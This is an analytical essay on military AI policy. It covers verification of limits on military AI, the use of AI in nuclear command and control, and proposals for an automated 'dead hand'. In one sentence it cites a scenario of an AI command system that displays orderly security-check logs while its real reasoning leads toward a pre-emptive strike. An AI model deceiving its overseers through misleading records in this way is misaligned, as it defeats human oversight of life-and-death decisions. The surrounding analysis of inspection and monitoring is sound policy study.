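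Congress has required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will write policy on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Officials that senior may have the authority that the Responsible AI Division lacks, but they are busy and unlikely to check individual projects.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is putting much more effort into fielding autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command in September and that a memo of November 30 calls for it to begin operating by October 2027. It is meant to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The Senate draft includes a similar command that could run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare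 Through Project Agincourt*. That would speed up testing, but the organisation under pressure to field a weapon would also judge whether it was ready. Allen and Chan's historical cases suggested giving responsibility for safety to an organisation formally tasked with it.

The recommendations that needed only research money did better. DARPA has funded work on making autonomous systems dependable, protecting AI models from deception, and detecting forged images and video. The recommendation to study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty has fared worst. A 2024 presidential memorandum had set limits on the government's own use of AI, including a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, according to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance.

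On Allen and Chan's scale, this record is a partial failure, the same grade they gave nuclear policy on catastrophic risk. The Pentagon had written rules for autonomous weapons before it had many of them, whereas it didn't have locks for nuclear weapons until it had many. No known accident with military AI has been catastrophic. But the nuclear grade took into account dangers as well as disasters, and the dangers of military AI are hard to count. The Senate draft would create a central record of failures and near misses. Without one, even the Pentagon may not know how close its AI systems have come to a serious accident.

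## Could anyone check that a state was keeping to limits on military AI?

A state can check another's compliance with an agreement from outside, with satellites and spies, or it can ask to send in inspectors. SALT I relied on outside methods alone because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would spy. New START used both. How well either method works depends on what the agreement limits.

### Why nuclear weapons can be checked

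Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Building the bomb itself is easier to hide because a state can do it in small laboratories, as Allison and Herzog point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

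A ban on producing the material is therefore much easier to check than a ban on turning it into a weapon. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a ban on weapon-building could require inspections at many military bases, where work on a bomb could pass for ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

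Missiles and bombers are large enough to count, and inspectors mostly use simple tools such as tape measures and scales. States also have to declare what they own. Baker argues that this helps even when they lie, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor, though by then Israel had bombed the site.

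Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, US-Russian weapon limits and test bans. Earlier systems did fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The inspectors' job was to check declared sites, not to look for secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers in states that agreed to them, including access to almost any location. Few states have tested these powers, so the lack of known major failures is weaker evidence than it sounds. Outsiders would also not know about a perfectly hidden violation.

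### Two missiles that looked alike

The Votkinsk plant in the Urals had assembled both the SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, and the longer-range SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and could scan the railcars that left it. They could not enter the plant, but eight times a year they could look into a canister of their choice.

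Inspectors at missile bases measured neutrons to establish which missile was inside a canister without learning how its warheads worked. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. After that, if a missile's reading differed from the standard by more than 50 percent, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

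The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile with a banned range, the 9M729, and left the treaty in 2019. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert, thought the 9M729 was probably a longer-range version of a permitted missile and looked the same as that missile.

The SS-20 was easier to identify than military AI because its three warheads were physically inside the canister, even if the canister looked like another missile's. Two computers can behave quite differently without any physical difference that an inspector could measure.

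### Two launch consoles

Suppose two rivals promise that a person will make every decision to launch a nuclear missile. An inspector visits a command post that has two launch consoles with identical hardware. Console A cannot send a launch command until an officer approves it. Console B also requires an officer's approval today, but a software update can make it launch on its own when warning data meet certain conditions.

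| Method | What the inspector could learn | How the host could defeat it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | How the state says each console works | Describe B as if it were A | The launch procedure |
| Demonstration | That both consoles wait for an officer today | Leave the automatic mode off | How long each step takes |
| Code inspection | Whether the code on display has an automatic mode | Display different code, or disguise the mode | Flaws that an enemy could use to block or forge an order |
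| Logs | Whether an officer approved past commands | Edit the logs, or keep some events out of them | Exercises, staffing and alert levels |
| Surprise visit | Whether the consoles match what the inspector saw before | Restore the old software while the inspector waits at the gate | The post's location and readiness |

A demonstration is of little use because the two consoles behave identically until someone installs the update. Code inspection could reveal the difference, but only if the inspector sees the code the console actually runs, and even then the host could disguise what that code is for. If the console uses machine learning, much of its behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so an inspector could have a complete copy and still not know what would make it launch.

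*AI Verification*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes limited software inspections to find out whether any AI in a system could control a restricted function. It also suggests using hashes to reveal later changes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file almost always produces a different hash. An inspector could record the hash of the system's software on one visit and compare it with the hash on the next.

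This would be a good way to detect a permanent change to console A. But a harmless repair also changes the hash, so the inspector would have to examine every update. The host could also install the automatic mode after the inspector left and remove it before the next visit. Someone could update a console in minutes, whereas adding warheads to a missile takes a crew and equipment.

A console's logs would cover only tests and exercises, because no country has fired a nuclear missile in war. The host could also hand over misleading logs without knowing it. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI command system that displays orderly records of security checks while its real reasoning leads towards a pre-emptive strike.

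Engineers could make inspection easier by having the officer give approval through a physical switch that breaks the launch circuit. The inspector could test the switch, much as New START inspectors counted the casings on a missile, but would still have to make sure that nothing could bypass it. If software elsewhere had written the order that the officer received, both consoles could pass inspection even though a machine had in effect made the decision.

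### What inspections give away

More thorough inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also reveal more secrets that could help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In each period, the first state can spend *k* on the weapon, with a probability λ of completing it. If it does not complete it, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. *G* is what the state would gain from having the weapon, compared with its position after the deal collapsed. *S* is the total benefit of the deal, which the other state can use to reward compliance. Ignoring the lower value that states place on the future, an agreement can hold if

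[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the first state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. The chance of detection must then be at least one in three if the weapon is worth 50, and at least two in three if it is worth 80.

More thorough inspections are more likely to detect cheating, but beyond some point they reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build weapons of its own, than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if inspections can detect cheating without revealing that much.

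Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused, partly because it feared inspectors would reveal what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

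Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. These cases show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it is the main obstacle.

The trade-off would be severe for nuclear command software, because the code that could prove an officer's role might also show an enemy how to stop a launch order from reaching the state's missiles. Coe and Vaynman's model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone learns of a weapon as soon as it is complete, whereas others might never learn that console B had an automatic mode.

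### Large training runs

Limits on training the largest AI models have the best chance of being checked. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft treaty would require states to move the vast majority of AI chips to declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

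Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Mauricio Baker proposed in 2023 that manufacturers build a recording mechanism into the chips, such as a log that reveals tampering, and that inspectors check that it is present and intact. States could then enforce a rule that large models for autonomous weapons must be trained to be harder to fool.

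Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the political problems would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. By Baker's rough calculations, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. States could start small, as international nuclear inspectors did with research reactors.

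The comparison is persuasive about politics, but it depends on methods for inspecting chips without exposing their owners' data. These methods did not exist in 2023, and nuclear history cannot show whether engineers can develop them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips did the work their owners reported and that nobody was hiding other large groups of chips. The scheme has six layers, so that if one failed, the others would still be useful.

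| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments help estimate total computation; trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
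| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

For example, suppose a company declares a training run that should have used 60 percent of a site's capacity, but inspectors estimate from the power meters that the chips ran at 90 percent. The company would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the declared run on computers they trusted and see whether they got the same result.

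Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. Until research advances, a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. The layers are also less independent politically than technically, because one government might employ the staff, guard the building and control the company that makes the chips.

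The scheme would not cover a small model in a weapon or a bunker, because it applies to projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months, far more than such a model needs. A launch system may not even need machine learning, since a few lines of ordinary code could order a launch when radar readings crossed a threshold. Inspectors might detect the training of a large military model, but not the copies that an army ran afterwards.

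### Autonomous weapons in the field

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that campaigns for limits on military robots, acknowledged that states could easily move from remotely piloted to autonomous weapons and might gain a military advantage by doing so (ICRAC, 2018). It concluded that a ban would need strong compliance measures.

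Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that secure records could help a state prove that people controlled its attacks. A control station could store the video that an operator saw, the order to fire and the time of each. The state could immediately send a hash of the record to an outside organisation. If a rival later claimed that a machine had chosen the target, the state could release the record, and the organisation could confirm that nobody had changed it since the attack.

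This would reduce the trade-off with security because the video would stay secret unless there was a dispute. But the hash would prove only that the record was unchanged. An operator might still have approved every target without looking, or the state might have kept some attacks out of the system.

Disputes over how a weapon was used are hard to settle without records. According to Lawfare, a UN report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone that way. A secure record of the drone's use might have settled the question, but forces in a civil war have little reason to keep one.

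In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining records with national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, make and store autonomous weapons. They argue that the risk of getting caught would outweigh the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating. Those benefits are less hypothetical now, because jamming in Ukraine regularly cuts drones off from their pilots and an autonomous drone can operate without that link.

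*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production for especially powerful weapons could be ready in two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers. Factory inspections would also miss any software that an army installed later. Records could help a willing state convince others that it was complying, but they would do little to stop an army from preparing an autonomous mode for use in a major war.

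### Software inside nuclear command

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) concludes that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in a nuclear context, because checking compliance would be daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections".

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, calls an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could watch submarines and missile silos being built, he argues, but AI is developed indoors and mostly for civilian needs. Inspectors would have to see the code that a computer was actually running, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. An agreement would also require governments to give up capabilities that might be useful. Lin recommends that states restrain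 their own use of AI instead.

Lin is right about console B, since no inspection that a nuclear-armed state would plausibly accept could rule out an automatic mode. But this conclusion does not extend to every military use of AI, because records of drone attacks and inspections of large data centres could provide useful, though imperfect, evidence.

An agreement that nobody can verify may still be worth having. Lin's argument against agreements starts with AI that could help one state destroy another's nuclear forces, for example by finding its submarines. A state that gave up such a capability while its rival cheated could be in serious danger. But Lin also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch, so governments would give up much less by promising not to do that.

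### Promises without inspectors

States often sign agreements that they have no formal way to check. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026). It calls this a fragile political choice, because such agreements contain nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known example of an arms treaty without formal verification. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the civilian uses of most biological research. They expect military AI to be even harder to check. Most parties have still kept to the convention. The United States had already decided that it was better off without biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted them and broke the convention.

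The convention may therefore have mainly affected states that already had little interest in the weapons. That can still be useful, because their interests may change. An official who wants to start a weapons programme must first persuade colleagues to break a treaty, and any of them might expose the plan. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but it did not overturn the balance of power, since the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

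The United States and Russia signed a nuclear agreement in 2002 that had no verification of its own, though for several years they could rely on inspections under an older treaty. US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance after that treaty expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Jeffrey Lewis dismissed the agreement as "domestic political theater", a fair criticism if Russia would have made the same cuts without it.

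Baker's 2023 argument for verification rests partly on the assumption that states face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Weak verification then makes cheating more tempting, and each side may cheat because it expects the other to. This reasoning does not apply to a weapon that offers its owner little or nothing.

Coe and Vaynman's formula leads to a similar conclusion. With the same invented numbers, a weapon worth 20 or less would need no monitoring, because the state would lose more when others learned about the finished weapon than it could expect to gain. But others might never learn about a hidden mode in console B. If a state felt sure of keeping the mode secret, its promise would be reliable only if it saw no advantage in the mode.

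A state with submarines that can survive an attack would probably gain little from a secret dead man's switch, which cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. The switch would only make retaliation more certain after the leaders were dead, at the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A state with a few land-based missiles and good reason to fear an attack on its leaders might see more value in one. The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 has probably strengthened that fear in some governments.

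The case for an unverified promise is much weaker when AI would give a state a real advantage over its rivals. If two navies promised not to use AI to hunt each other's missile submarines, each would have a strong reason to cheat and no good way to know whether the other was cheating.

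## What would AI do in nuclear command and control, and why do some want it there?

Nuclear command has relied on computers since the 1950s, when the United States built SAGE, a network that combined radar reports to track Soviet bombers. According to Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, American NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) had more than 200 separate systems. Engineers could put AI into almost any of them because machine learning, as Herbert Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, is just another way of programming a computer. Some uses would be routine, such as a word processor that completes a clerk's sentences, while others would shape what a president believes during an attack.

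### The functions of nuclear command

| Function | Existing automation | What AI could add | Distance from the launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and early warning | Software detects engine heat and calculates where a missile will land | Faster recognition of missiles, decoys and harmless objects | Very close |
| Fusing intelligence | Databases and shared displays | Links between scattered reports and images | Close in a crisis |
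| Planning and targeting | Programs that calculate routes and weapon effects | Better routes; faster matching of weapons to targets | Far in peacetime, close if plans change during a war |
| Advising leaders | Prepared options and displays | Forecasts of how an enemy would respond | Very close |
| Authenticating and sending orders | Codes and several independent links | New routes around damaged links | Immediately after it |
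| Defending networks | Software that detects intruders | Recognition of unfamiliar attacks | Indirect, though an intruder could reach other functions |
| Maintenance | Scheduled checks | Prediction of which parts will fail | Far |
| Guiding delivery vehicles | Guidance to a preset target | Avoidance of obstacles and defences | After it |

In the United States, analysts at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, check a warning before it reaches political leaders. In Russia, an automatic warning goes directly to the leadership, while an operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake.

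AI could compare the heat of a missile's engine with earlier launches from the same site, so that analysts could start their assessment before radars confirmed the launch. Hruby and Miller expect AI to speed up the assessment of ballistic missiles only modestly, but to help more with hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radars detect late. Software trained on the possible flight paths could predict a missile's target. Its predictions would improve the longer it tracked the missile, but waiting for a better prediction would leave a leader less time to decide. Engineers would also have to train the software largely on simulated flights, because so few real ones have taken place.

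The Cuban missile crisis illustrates how combining intelligence better could help commanders. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) recounts that analysts did not connect the two sightings until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade an island that probably held nuclear warheads. Software that made the connection sooner could have warned them.

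In planning, the risk of using AI depends more on the time available than on the task. Lin considers AI fairly safe for choosing targets in advance, when officers can check its work, but much riskier for choosing them during an attack. Time pressure is also a problem when AI advises leaders, and so is the difficulty of testing its predictions. An AI system might play out a crisis against itself thousands of times to estimate how an enemy would respond, much as programs learn chess. But chess has fixed rules and a known winner, whereas nobody can test a model of nuclear war against a real one. Hruby and Miller cite RAND researchers who thought ordinary programs could already give a leader options quickly.

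AI looks more useful for keeping communications working. It could monitor the whole network and redirect messages when an attack destroys a link. A government that could restore its links quickly would have less reason to treat an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war. AI could also recognise the signs of a cyberattack, as commercial security software has done for years. However, it would create a new vulnerability, since attackers could try to corrupt its training data.

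Maintenance is the least controversial use of AI. Guiding the weapons is more contentious, even though it happens after the launch decision. A ballistic missile flies to a target that people chose beforehand. The new American B-21 bomber may fly some missions without a crew, but the United States plans to keep nuclear missions under human control. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Both could travel for a long time without contact with their operators. Hruby and Miller recommend a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven.

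### What is publicly known about current use

In June 2026, the military AI analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the online defence magazine War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattacks. Their account of the Pentagon's priorities is informed, but it cannot rule out secret programmes.

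In 2025 Lin wrote that nobody outside government knew how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Hruby and Miller had mentioned one likely example of such a use, a NORAD project called Pathfinder that combines data from military, commercial and other government sensors. Reports of its development do not show whether NORAD would rely on it to assess a nuclear attack.

The evidence on Russia and China is thinner, and most of what Hruby and Miller collected dates from 2021 or earlier. Russia opened a command centre in Moscow in 2014 to assess threats and direct nuclear and conventional military action, and later announced that it would add AI for decision-making. The announcement is good evidence of Russia's intentions but weaker evidence that it built the system. Russia's claim that the centre had three times the Pentagon's computing power sounds like a boast. Media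 reports that Russia's dead hand uses AI are unconfirmed.

China has openly expressed interest in AI that helps commanders make decisions. Researchers have also found early signs that it may plan to use AI in early warning and targeting. Claims that China's hypersonic glide vehicle is partly autonomous are speculation, because Chinese officials have not confirmed them. China's AI industry has advanced greatly since 2021, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what its nuclear forces can do now.

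### "Left of launch"

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The clearest example is the Pentagon's "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. The name refers to a timeline, where events before the launch lie to its left. The term seems to have first appeared publicly in a 2014 memo by the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, according to The New Republic. The methods now include cyberattacks, sabotage and pre-emptive strikes on launchers.

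These operations depend on finding missiles and judging whether someone is about to fire them, tasks that suit AI. Rhombus Power, the company with the $200 million Air Force contract, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. Its officials say the company also helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. They have an interest in making this claim, but the same software could plausibly calm one crisis and encourage a strike in another.

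Software can be dangerous even when it is accurate. North Korea relies on mobile launchers that are hard to find. If it believed American AI could track them, it might plan to fire at the first warning, or even to strike first, for fear of losing them. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar argument about the 2019 American missile defence review, which added attacks on launchers to the usual defences. She thought the combination amounted to a first-strike capability.

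Conventional and nuclear systems are also becoming harder to separate. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and JADC2, the network meant to connect American conventional forces, would have to inform each other. A mistake by AI in the conventional network could therefore reach nuclear commanders. Lin gives another example, in which AI is authorized to attack an enemy's satellites with conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was coming. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would not cover the AI in either of these conventional systems.

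### The case for AI in nuclear command

Most supporters of AI in NC3 want it to provide better information and make weapons safer to handle, while people still decide whether to launch. Their best argument is that AI could save time. If software cut a minute from detection and assessment, a president would have another minute to question whether the warning was real. If it could also tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one or a decoy, the president could respond to the actual attack instead of assuming the worst.

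AI could also reduce human error. Watch officers get tired, and they may see only part of the evidence. Software can check every sensor continuously and look for patterns that suggest a faulty one. Supporters can fairly point out that the existing system is not a safe baseline for comparison. It has produced several serious false alarms, and those dangers would remain if AI were left out.

If AI made intruders easier to detect, a government could trust its own network more and would have less reason to fear that hackers had disabled its forces. An enemy would also have less hope of disabling them. Hruby and Miller therefore think that AI for cybersecurity would probably make a nuclear crisis more stable, as long as neither side gained a large lead.

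AI might strengthen human control by improving checks on the people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program disqualifies people for reasons such as financial trouble, alcohol problems and security violations. It must continuously evaluate everyone in the program, which produces a lot of records. Lin suggests that software could flag worrying cases for a person to review and help confirm someone's identity from patterns such as the way they walk. A false flag could damage a career, but officials would have time to correct the mistake.

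These arguments are strong for particular uses, but weaker where the benefit depends on a leader using the extra time well. Faster warning could lead to a faster decision instead of a more careful one. Hruby and Miller also noted that engineers lacked good methods for testing whether such software was reliable enough.

Lin proposes six criteria for deciding which uses are less risky. The table applies them to three uses, though most of the ratings are judgments that Lin did not make.

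| Criterion | Predictive maintenance | Early warning | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | In part | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most | No |
| People can check the output against known facts | Yes | For missile tests, but hardly for a real attack | No |
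| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | If the older system stays in place | Depends on the design |
| Something can limit the worst effects of a failure | Yes | Perhaps, if independent sensors disagree | Only if someone could disable a missile in flight |

Lin writes that a use of AI makes more sense the more criteria it meets, but that nobody can weigh them on a single scale. Counting them could therefore mislead, because a system might meet five of the six and still be unacceptable if its failure could start a nuclear war.

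### The proposal for an American dead hand

The boldest proposal would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

Lowther and McGiffin begin by arguing that warning time has been shrinking for decades. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s, and ballistic missiles cut this to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They also fear that stealthy cruise missiles could approach undetected and destroy parts of the nuclear command, control and communications system before the main attack.

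An enemy that could kill the president, or cut the president off from American forces, might hope to escape retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin believe this hope would weaken deterrence even if most American weapons survived. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct American forces to carry it out.

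Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces better able to survive an attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would then have to accept that many Americans might die before it responded.
- It could rely on intelligence to reveal that an enemy was preparing an attack, and strike first.
- It could place its own missiles close to its rivals' territory, so that they had equally little warning and might agree to limits.

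They found serious drawbacks in all three, and a policy of striking first would be dangerous. But they are more hesitant in the article than its title suggests. They acknowledge that AI has failed many times and that it could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games. They write that whether America builds such a system is "not our primary concern". They argue more firmly that American nuclear planning does not take enough account of shrinking decision time.

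The name "dead hand" is also misleading, because this system could launch missiles while the president was alive and able to decide. The ban that Allen and Chan suggested in 2017 would therefore not cover it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a dead hand system called Perimeter, which began operating in 1985 or 1986. In the usual account, officers would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then watch for the radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure caused by nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion and communication with the leadership had been lost, Perimeter would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

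Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the command rockets could also launch automatically. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records interviews with several of them. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines in 1993 that he and his staff had designed sensors to launch the rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The head of his institute and a senior Communist Party official approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Korobushin had himself told Hines about the system a few months before Surikov's interview.

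Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had stopped developing automatic systems because it considered them too dangerous and unreliable. But several others said the military had deployed the automatic trigger for use only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

Surikov's account deserves some weight, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. It is also compatible with the usual account, in which officers in the bunker still decide whether to fire. Outside descriptions often leave unclear whether the officers or the machine would make that decision. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which fits a system with or without officers in the bunker. Horowitz,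 Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call it "semi-automated" and note that some former officials denied that it ever entered operational service. The evidence is much stronger for a system that passed authority to people than for one that could launch by itself.

Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet side, unlike the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which existed to frighten the enemy. Two of Wired's Russian sources, including the former colonel Valery Yarynich, said this was its makers' aim, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation was certain, they could wait to see whether a warning was real. This fits with Surikov's remark that informed Soviet leaders favoured striking first, mainly because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. The aim of restraint also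 helps to explain why Perimeter was kept secret, which would have made no sense for a deterrent.

Perimeter probably still exists. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that it works and has been improved. Hruby and Miller describe it as a backup to Kazbek, Russia's main command network. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, Kazbek carries warnings to three briefcases, which in 1995 were with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

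### Are automated threats more believable?

A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. In theory, handing a launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

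In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea with surveys in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin first gave NATO a vague warning. They then read a version in which he threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. Some read that people would control the launch, and others that AI would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

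Among 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat under human control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more believable than the one under human control, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

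The researchers also surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 percent in each case, so automation did not make the threat more believable to them. But their support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can reason or bargain with a computer.

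The results for MPs are mixed, and they matter most because politicians would have to make the decision. A real government would also lack the confirmation that the researchers supplied. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be unlikely to reveal its launch software to prove it was telling the truth, and that it would have good reason to bluff. But they argue that even a doubtful claim might work if the target thought it had a reasonable chance of being true.

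This research is better evidence for why an aggressor might want automation than for why the United States would need it. The Russian threat in the survey was hard to believe because Russia would be starting a nuclear war over a conventional intervention. A promise to retaliate after a large nuclear attack on American soil is much easier to believe, whether or not the launch is automated. Automation also had a drawback in the first survey, where the public thought it made an accidental launch more than 13 percentage points more likely, though the MPs saw no significant difference.

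### The replies to the dead hand proposal

A month after Lowther and McGiffin's article appeared, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied that the new Russian weapons reduce warning time much less than the two had claimed. Over long distances, the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they have less idea where it will land. The Poseidon torpedo could attack a port but could not reach the American nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades.

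More importantly, the United States always has missile submarines at sea that could retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that submarines are of little use if nobody is alive to give them an order. This is the strongest part of their case, since they are concerned with command as well as the survival of weapons.

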